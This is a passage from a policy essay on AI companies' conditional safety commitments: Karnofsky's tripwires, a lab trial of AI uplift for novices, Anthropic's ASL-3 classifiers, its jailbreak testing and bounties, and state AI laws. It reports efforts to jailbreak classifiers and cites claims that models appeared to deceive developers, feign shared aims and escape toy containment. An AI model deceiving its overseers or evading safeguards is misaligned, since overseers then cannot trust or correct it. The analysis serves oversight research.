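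The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and attempt five tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them the tasks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

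The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI help cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given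 the model's assumptions) from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that, at the success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even a larger trial with the same outcome would not have settled whether the models had crossed Karnofsky's tripwire. His suggested threshold is an absolute success rate of more than 10%, and four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. The tasks were easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a ready-made laboratory, worked on separate and partly simplified tasks, and did not have to obtain materials or release anything. But participants had only 39 sessions, or 156 hours,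 whereas someone working full-time for six months would have about 1,000. They also could not ask other people for help, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A failed test rules out a capability only if the test is easier than a real attempt in every important respect, and this test was harder in several.

The age of the models matters too. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' transcripts and also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back. They reported that a 2026 model gave the right recommendations where a mid-2025 one had given the wrong ones. The next model can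 therefore remove the barrier of bad advice, though it may not make up for a lack of manual skill.

Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their trial is still better evidence than a question set, because it shows that high scores do not guarantee success in a laboratory. But almost eight months passed between its first session and its publication, long enough for developers to release several new models. Developers can therefore learn a great deal about the danger from such a slow trial and still not be warned in time.

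Karnofsky (2026) later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the evidence had turned out less clear than he had hoped, leaving Anthropic in what he called a "grey zone". He noted that more than nine months after the company activated stronger safeguards in May 2025, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and the company could not make a good enough case that it was low.

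### The limits Karnofsky admitted

In the Carnegie paper, Karnofsky described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping". Nobody knew how large the risks were, how to tell whether a model had a dangerous capability, or how to show that safeguards were sufficient. Many tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He warned against assuming that if-then commitments would be ready to contain extreme dangers if AI progressed fast enough to create them in the next few years.

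He also thought that testers would probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, since later improvements could bring out abilities that a test had missed. He doubted that the framework could ever be cautious enough for people who thought the risks were huge and imminent. His own views were not far from theirs, since he had written a year earlier that he would pause immediately if he could.

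Commitments written in advance could miss the most important dangers, including some that nobody had thought of. Karnofsky answered in part that strong security for a model's weights would help against many threats, foreseen or not. He conceded that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Society may have to handle those harms by noticing them and reacting.

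He was just as doubtful that voluntary promises would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also expected any given capability to become cheaper over time, so that more developers could reach it and fewer would follow the same rules. He still wanted strict regulation in the long run, and thought international coordination would probably be needed too, but he noted that even regulation might hold back responsible developers while others rushed ahead.

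### The escape clause

Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause to deal with rivals who do not follow them. Under his sample wording, a developer may stop honouring its commitments if such a rival is "close to building more capable models than ours". He referred readers to METR for more detailed language.

METR's sample text sets much more demanding requirements. The developer would have to exhaust other remedies, admit that its scaling was no longer safe, and have strong reason to think that others were pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models. It would also have to ask the US government for its views and work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. The text describes this as "a dire situation".

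Under Karnofsky's shorter version, a developer could continue without lobbying for limits or telling anyone that it was taking a catastrophic risk. Companies would be easier to persuade to sign this version, and would find it easier to use. Both versions also depend on a judgement about competitors, who keep much of their work secret. A developer under pressure to continue would be deciding for itself how close its rivals were, and capability evaluations of its own models could not show whether it was right.

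In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that the situation was not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments. The clause mattered again in 2026, when readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued about what he had originally promised. One reader cited the general form in the Carnegie paper, in which the developer will delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this applied only when others delay too. Karnofsky replied that his writing on the subject had relied on policy action and had generally discussed escape clauses.

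The paper supports him, since it contains the clause. But the clause appears well after the general form, among the framework's limitations, as something that commitments "can" contain. A reader could reasonably take the promise to delay as the rule and the clause as a rare exception. If the industry normally has competitors who do not follow the same commitments, the exception covers most of the cases in which the promise would matter.

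### From company policies to regulation

Karnofsky gave an example of how events might unfold after September 2024:

- Over the next one to two years, more companies would publish if-then commitments, perhaps joined by governments and civil society groups. Organisations that already had them would learn which procedures worked.
- Starting in one to two years, attention would move to formal industry standards and to outside auditors who could check whether companies kept their word.
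- Perhaps as soon as about two years after the paper, the practices would be mature enough for standards, and policymakers could base regulation on commitments that had proved practical.

The first step went roughly as he described. Three leading developers had detailed policies when he wrote, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published them. Some governments also wrote parts of these policies into law.

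His timeline put regulation last because he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, supported if-then commitments but wanted a legal duty sooner. Its author thought governments should require companies to write and keep commitments, but let the companies decide the contents for now. The author expected companies to ignore their promises under competitive pressure if no law bound them. The author also thought a law might come too late if lawmakers waited until a model crossed a tripwire and then took two more years to pass it.

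In December 2024, Karnofsky moved closer to this view in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*. He suggested that laws could require companies to publish risk management practices with certain features, such as outside audits, but let the companies decide the details. Governments could also set up institutes with expert staff but limited powers, and give them more authority later if they earned it.

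In the same article he answered critics who, like Campos, found company policies vague compared with risk management in nuclear power. He compared early commitments to a "minimum viable product", the first version that a technology company releases and then improves. He wrote that the rigour critics wanted could take decades to achieve, and that the likely alternative until then was almost no risk management. He thought critics would do better to press companies on how often they revised their policies and whether they resolved the questions they had left open. He found few public updates, so the companies were not doing especially well by that standard.

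The comparison has a weakness. A technology company can release a flawed product and fix it after customers complain, but an AI developer whose commitment misses a warning about a catastrophic weapon may learn of the flaw from the catastrophe. Early release works better for procedures a developer can practise safely, such as testing and security, than for deciding where to set the tripwire.

### Six possible tripwires

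The weapons example was one of several that companies had in mind. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), published on 10 December, proposed six tripwire capabilities. Karnofsky noted that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them, and he set out his own criteria. A tripwire should involve a plausible threat that strict safeguards could reduce, suggest what the hardest practical test would be, and describe a capability that might emerge fairly soon. The threat should also carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage to society, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

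| Tripwire capability | Hardest practical test | Potential damage, according to Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a novice on a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty | Trillions of dollars plausible |
| Bringing the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states up to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally require top experts | Possibly much more than a natural pandemic |
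| Bringing such a state's cyber operations up to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber specialists attack organisations that have agreed to take part | Hard to estimate; a weaker case than some of the others |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software vulnerabilities | Specialists see whether the model greatly increases their rate of discovery | Tens of billions of dollars a year plausible; also a weaker case |
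| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Experts try to beat the best known cost of changing a vote | Hard to quantify |
| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | The model attempts real research tasks, while developers look for faster progress overall | Speculative, but possibly extreme |

The damage criterion excludes some obvious misuses. A model that was very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would see the early cases and improve their defences before the losses became enormous. Karnofsky also did not think every tripwire should lead to the same restrictions. If a model was extremely persuasive, the best response might be to let everyone use it for persuasion, so that rule-breakers did not gain an advantage.

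The last tripwire would require the most preparation. Karnofsky thought that a model able to automate AI research could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers to a field whose top teams had a few hundred each. Progress might then become so fast that many other dangers appeared before anyone had prepared for them. No company could supply by itself all the safeguards that might be needed, including protection against the best foreign spies, international coordination to prevent a violent race, and a plan for detecting models that sought power against their developers' wishes.

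Karnofsky called the list a sketch and left serious objections unanswered. He and his collaborators had made only rough estimates of the damage. He thought companies should write down commitments anyway, because they were building more capable models without waiting for thorough research.

### Have developers already passed the conditions?

Conditions written in advance are supposed to prevent people from getting used to each new capability and loosening the conditions for a pause. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 post, claims that people have already done this. It describes a hypothetical commitment from 2020, in which developers would have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. By 2025, according to the post, models had done all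 of these things or come close.

The author concludes that companies should now pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. The author thinks a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it definitely is, so it hardly matters if readers dispute whether models had met each condition.

The argument does not show that developers broke promises, because no developer made these promises in 2020. The author also chose the conditions after seeing what models could do. Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could invent a 2020 commitment whose conditions no model had met. Two of the conditions are too weak to justify a halt by Karnofsky's criteria. Many ordinary coding assistants have some ability to act as agents, and a model that escapes in a toy example may not be able to escape from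 a real company. People have learned since 2020 that a model can have such abilities without causing a catastrophe, and a sensible policy should take that into account.

The condition about deception is harder to dismiss. A model would not trigger any of Karnofsky's six tripwires by deceiving its developers or pretending to share their aims. He treated protection against such models as a safeguard that should be ready by the time AI could automate AI research, and he mentioned evasion of oversight only as a possible further tripwire. A developer could therefore follow his list while its models showed growing signs of misalignment, as long as they remained below the six thresholds.

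The post also identifies a weakness in commitments that companies can revise. A developer may change a condition because it has learned something or because complying is about to become expensive, and outsiders often cannot tell which. They could judge better if the developer had to publish the old condition beside the new one, say whether any model had met the old one, and explain why meeting it no longer called for a pause. Developers could still abandon a bad rule from 2020, but they would find it harder to drop a good rule without outsiders noticing.

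The advice to stop at potential danger is close to Karnofsky's idea of a buffer, and his later experience gives it some support. In 2026 he wrote that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would appear early enough to protect the public and clearly enough to persuade governments to act. If the evidence stays ambiguous for years, a developer that waits for a definite answer may never pause. But a commitment that ambiguous evidence can trigger will also produce more false alarms, and people who doubt the danger, whose support was the main advantage of a conditional pause, will be much less likely to accept it.

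## Anthropic's activation of stronger safeguards in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would be the first to run under ASL-3 safeguards, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The company acted because it could no longer show that the model was safe enough without them, although it had not shown that the model needed them.

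### Why Anthropic acted without proof

The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such a weapon. The tripwire in Karnofsky's Carnegie paper is similar but also includes figures for money, time and the chance of success.

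The policy required Anthropic to show, after thorough testing, that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, which meant applying ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need ASL-4.

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had passed this check but had improved on some tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards running before they became necessary, and expected to learn from faults in its first attempt.

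The tests of Opus 4 supported the decision. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several of the stand-in tasks, including planning how to acquire a virus, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it was not close to the threshold.

A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was applying the stricter standard proactively, which is accurate because it made the decision before it had the test results. But once the tests had failed to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, the policy would have required ASL-3 anyway. At this threshold, Anthropic's RSP required stronger safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil had complained in 2023 that RSPs let development continue until someone provides such proof.

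The rule's caution depends on how much evidence Anthropic requires before it declares a model far enough below the threshold. One critic, writing the day after the announcement, doubted that the company could rule out that Sonnet 4 had crossed the threshold, since models already outscored expert virologists on some of the best available tests. The critic also thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed it, and that their safeguards were much weaker.

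Anthropic had its safeguards in place at launch, so it did not have to hold the model back. The case is therefore good evidence on whether a commitment can get safeguards built in time, but almost no evidence on whether a company would hold back a finished model that lacked them.

### What ASL-3 required

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capability. The security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the model's weights, including criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not require this protection against state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or against about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

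In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet reliably quantify the risk, so it interpreted the "robust" standard as a duty to find the most likely routes to a weapon and place significant obstacles in them. This interpretation does not answer Campos's 2023 objection that RSPs never specified how much risk was acceptable.

Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it was most worried about "universal jailbreaks", methods that get around a model's protections for most questions on a subject. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use one. With the new safeguards, it expected that a publicly known jailbreak that left the model's answers largely intact would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

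That could still mean 36 to 73 days a year. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much an attacker could get from the model on such a day. Anthropic thought that sustained advice mattered far more than a single session, but it admitted that someone might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without further help.

### Classifiers and limits on outgoing data

The main deployment safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block dangerous material. Anthropic wrote a description of prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model was still trained to refuse requests involving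 those three.

Slower but more accurate systems looked for jailbreaks that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for others. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some researchers, could apply for exemptions.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Most were standard practice in careful organisations, such as requiring a second person to approve any access to the model's weights. The unusual one was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that this limit would slow down a thief who had already broken in. To use invented numbers, if the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes an hour, the theft would take 100 hours, and the security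 team would have about four days to notice it.

Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary. It hoped eventually to set the limit so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would find it very hard to finish the theft before being detected.

### How well the classifiers worked

Anthropic published results from several kinds of test, most of which it ran or organised itself.

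| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge to get answers to eight questions on chemical weapons | Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. | An earlier and larger set of classifiers than the one Anthropic deployed |
| Attacks by 405 invited testers | In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. | Also an earlier version |
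| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised in known ways to make 10,000 prompts | Classifiers blocked 99.7%. | Known methods only |
| Successful attacks collected from an earlier bug bounty | The new classifiers scored 98.3%, against 93.1% for the earlier ones. | Attackers had not designed these attacks to beat the new classifiers. |
| Retraining on variations of reported jailbreaks | The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. | More harmless biology questions blocked |

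The two large human trials provide the least evidence about the system that customers used, though they look the most impressive. Anthropic had made the deployed classifiers smaller and aimed for fewer wrongful refusals, and it warned that these changes might make them easier to beat. The questions in the public challenge were about chemical weapons, which the deployed classifiers did not initially cover. Testers also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before launch, and Anthropic said it had a fix for each.

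A jailbreak can also make a model less useful. In the public challenge, the answers attackers obtained scored about 31% lower on average than those of a model without safeguards. But the attackers could move on as soon as they had a passing score, so stopping early may explain some of the gap.

In a small trial, Anthropic gave 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than either other group. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

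With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade a model's answers less. The result for the unprotected model is stronger evidence because the effect was large enough to show up even in so small a trial. It suggests that the model could give enough help, at least at the planning stage, to justify the classifiers.

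The burden of wrongful refusals is harder to judge. In the retraining test, the classifiers blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in one set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. These are hard questions close to the forbidden subject, so the rate for ordinary users should be far lower. Anthropic gave no figure for everyday traffic, saying only that it had cut such errors significantly since the research stage and expected them to affect a narrow range of requests. Biologists, who bear most of the burden, would want a more precise answer.

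### The security change eight days earlier

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 14 May, eight days before the announcement. Anthropic described it as a "minor revision" that amended one footnote. The footnote specified which company insiders the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights.

| | Insiders the standard did not have to stop |
|---|---|
| Before 14 May | Only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
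| From 14 May | All state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders |

The effect of the change depends on the definition of "sophisticated". Anthropic applied the word to anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, regardless of skill. The main text of the standard still listed employees among the threats it covered, but after the change this meant only employees who neither had such access nor could request it.

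The critic who had doubted the ruling on Sonnet 4 thought this could be a large reduction. Anthropic had not said how many people had access or what counted as a system that processes weights, and much of its technical staff might qualify. The critic also questioned whether the company could claim to be well protected against organised criminals without being protected against its own staff, since hackers typically get in by taking over an employee's account.

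According to the critic, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that stolen weights were a small part of the risk from amateurs making weapons. The critic replied that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely. ASL-3 security would also have to protect every later model up to the ASL-4 threshold, by which time theft could matter much more.

The timing also raised suspicion, because if Anthropic's security already met the old standard, it is hard to see why the company needed to lower the standard just before launch. The critic thought Anthropic might briefly have breached its own policy, between concluding that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold and changing the footnote. But the critic also listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep, and did not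 think slightly weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

Karnofsky's later account suggests that Anthropic itself was unclear about what the standard required. He wrote in February 2026 that some people had believed ASL-3 should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. If so, the revision settled an internal disagreement in favour of the less strict reading, shortly before the company had to comply. That reading may have been more sensible, but Anthropic chose it when the stricter one would have been most burdensome.

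A later dispute concerned partner companies that run Anthropic's models on their own machines. Another critic feared that tens or even hundreds of people at these companies might count as sophisticated insiders and so fall outside the standard. An Anthropic employee replied that, as he understood it, the company was highly protected against partners' staff who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He added that this was not his decision and he did not know all the details. The critic remained unconvinced, and neither could settle the matter in public.

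Anthropic had also dropped a commitment in its first RSP, from 2023, to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the freelance journalist Lovely (2025) pointed out that the company had now released a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4.

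It did, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against them. But in version 2.2, Anthropic promised only to give more information about the ASL-4 safeguards in a future update. Lovely also noted that the original promise had included specific tests as warning signs, which were still missing. Anthropic had not broken the policy in force in May 2025, but someone who had relied on the 2023 promise would have had to follow two years of revisions to learn that it no longer applied.

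### Did the policy make the work happen?

A forcing function is a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. In February 2026, Karnofsky judged how well Anthropic's RSP had served as one. By then he had worked at the company for a year, had helped write its report on the deployment safeguards, and was leading the rewrite of the policy. He had reasons to point out both the successes of an idea he had promoted since 2023 and the flaws that justified the rewrite.

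He called resistance to jailbreaks a partial success and believed that Anthropic would not have achieved it without something very much like its RSP. Researchers had prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, but he considered its role in coordinating staff just as important. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap and fast, while other staff dealt with annoyed customers, ruled on requests for exemptions and made sure that partners used the same protections. Many of them had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, but they had a reason to cooperate because the leadership had publicly adopted the goal.

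The published report had a similar effect. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often objected that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This pressure doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to pause, which may be why Karnofsky thought it would continue after the company removed its pause commitment.

The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to concentrate on protecting the weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. He thought the hiring was good and the data limits were a reasonable bet, but he worried that the company had neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. In May 2025, 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the standard anticipated.

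Karnofsky was "pretty uncertain" that even the results on jailbreaks justified the effort. The safeguards addressed the risk of novices with chemical or biological weapons, which he did not consider one of the very worst dangers from AI. He thought the same people might have been better employed building weaker protections across more subjects. He was more confident that the episode showed an RSP could make a company finish a difficult job involving many departments.

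Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed its RSP that month. It said that the policy had given it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards and that it had implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. It also noted that some other companies had since introduced classifiers against biological weapons. Those companies may have followed Anthropic's example, but they might equally have done so without an RSP, because the technique works and a company would be embarrassed if its model helped someone make a biological weapon.

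Independent observers support part of the account. Lovely wrote that Anthropic appeared to be keeping most of its commitments and had taken substantial measures without being certain that they were necessary. The critic of the security change also welcomed the safeguards and thought most other companies had worse policies. Both could confirm that the safeguards existed and compare them with competitors' safeguards, but they could not see what Anthropic would have done without its RSP. The claim that the RSP caused the work therefore rests mainly on the word of people inside the company.

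### The grey zone

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. More than nine months later, Anthropic was still in Karnofsky's grey zone, unable to show that the risk was either high or low. According to Anthropic, its models by then passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, and slower studies ended only after stronger models had come out.

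Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still to come, but didn't name it. This was probably the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In its announcement the same day, Anthropic said it had supported a laboratory trial and linked to the paper by Hong and colleagues. One of the trial's two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic shares its safety work. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

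The evidence remained ambiguous. In Anthropic's own 24-person trial, an unprotected model helped novices write much better plans, but in the laboratory trial, access to AI did not clearly help novices complete the work. These results will alarm people who think planning is the main obstacle and reassure those who think manual skill matters more. Neither trial covered the whole process, and the participants did not all use the same models.

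The earlier calculation treated detection as a single step, but the case of Opus 4 suggests that it has two parts. Anthropic found enough evidence to act on its own in time, but not enough to persuade anyone else, and it conceded that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking governments or competitors to act. People who see RSPs mainly as a way to get safeguards built can count May 2025 as a success, but it offers much less encouragement to anyone who hoped, as Karnofsky did in 2023, that evidence of danger would build support for a wider pause.

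Anthropic could tolerate the uncertainty at ASL-3 because it could build the safeguards by itself and still release the model. Karnofsky did not believe this would be true of ASL-4, which required protection against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought its models might well need that protection within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to achieve it by then except by pausing or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. A rule that had taken some engineering time and annoyed some biologists in 2025 could then have stopped Anthropic's development altogether, on evidence that would not convince anyone else to stop.

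## What laws and international pledges took from company policies

Supporters of RSPs expected governments to eventually make the commitments binding on everyone, with company policies as the minimum. Since 2023, California, New York and Illinois have required the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, and the European Union has a code with similar duties. None of the three states specifies when a developer must stop.

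### The promise made in Seoul

The most widely accepted commitment to a conditional pause is voluntary. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

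Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how the company would keep the risks below those thresholds. If they cannot do so, the companies commit "in the extreme" "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the full text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

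This is an if-then commitment much like METR's, and it has no escape clause. Developers did not stop training more powerful models after the 2023 open letter, but fourteen months later sixteen companies promised to stop if a certain condition was met. That is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that conditional commitments are easier to adopt.

The promise was also easy to make, because each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and can change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. A company could therefore move a threshold that its model is about to cross.

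There was already some reason to doubt that companies would comply. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but three of them had not given the British institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The British technology department said the agreements "speak for themselves" when the magazine asked about making the new commitments mandatory.

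*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks similar to its RSP by early 2026. The count is not limited to companies that signed in Seoul. If it is complete, at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had no such framework a year after the deadline.

Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the frameworks were less independent of one another than their number suggests. Outside judgements of their quality have been lukewarm. California's legislature found in 2025 that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient to protect the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought that the EU's code set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices".

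### What the rules require

The table compares the Seoul commitments with the four sets of rules that followed. In the three states, these duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Miotti and Wasil wanted to bar every company from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of that threshold.

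| | Have a safety policy? | Follow it? | Outside checks? | Stop at a threshold? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Promised, in public | Promised | Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | Promised, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's own thresholds | Voluntary, from May 2024 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Yes, for signatories | Independent evaluation of models | No threshold fixed in advance, but signatories must ensure that risks are acceptable | Published July 2025; a voluntary way to meet binding duties |
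| California, SB 53 | Yes, in public | Yes | No audit | Only if the developer's own policy requires it | In force from 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes, in public | Yes | No audit | Only if the developer's own policy requires it | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, in public | Yes | Annual independent audit | Only if the developer's own policy requires it | Signed July 2026; policy and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |

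The EU code comes closest to requiring a pause. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter, chaired one of the working groups. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most advanced models on the European market. Signing the code is one way to meet those duties, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

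Signatories adopt a framework to ensure that the "systemic" risks from their models are acceptable. Before releasing a new model, they have to identify those risks, estimate how likely and severe each one is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. They must also generally bring in independent evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

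Campos had asked for several of these steps in 2023. The code implies a conditional pause on release, because a developer that cannot make a risk acceptable has no obvious way to release the model without breaking its commitment. But developers judge for themselves, at least initially, whether a risk is acceptable, and Campos had opposed letting them do so.

### How a state can enforce a company's own promise

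California took a different approach in SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. The Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, and how it reviews those safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Act doesn't set any threshold or safeguard itself. This approach is close to what Karnofsky suggested in December 2024.

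The duty to comply is the important part of the Act for conditional pauses, because it makes a voluntary promise to pause enforceable once the developer puts it into the framework that the Act requires. If a developer's framework promises to stop training when a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, and the developer continues anyway, California's attorney general could sue.

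The developer can get around this by rewriting the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It can also pay the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, equal to 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

A company can also leave a promise to pause out of the legal document. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, as Williams and Freund note, so a promise that appears only in its RSP may not be enforceable as part of that framework. The Act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a dishonest RSP. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind would probably not be in violation.

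Enforcement may even discourage ambitious promises. A company that risks only some embarrassment by breaking a commitment can promise more than it is sure it can deliver, but its lawyers will be more careful about a document that the attorney general can use in court.

California's rules still give outsiders more information than they had before. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. This information could help outsiders notice that a condition has been met, although the Act leaves the response to the company.

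### The stop that New York removed

New York's legislature went further at first. The original RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, would have required safeguards against unreasonable risk and prohibited some deployments outright. Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a model's part in certain weapons or crimes.

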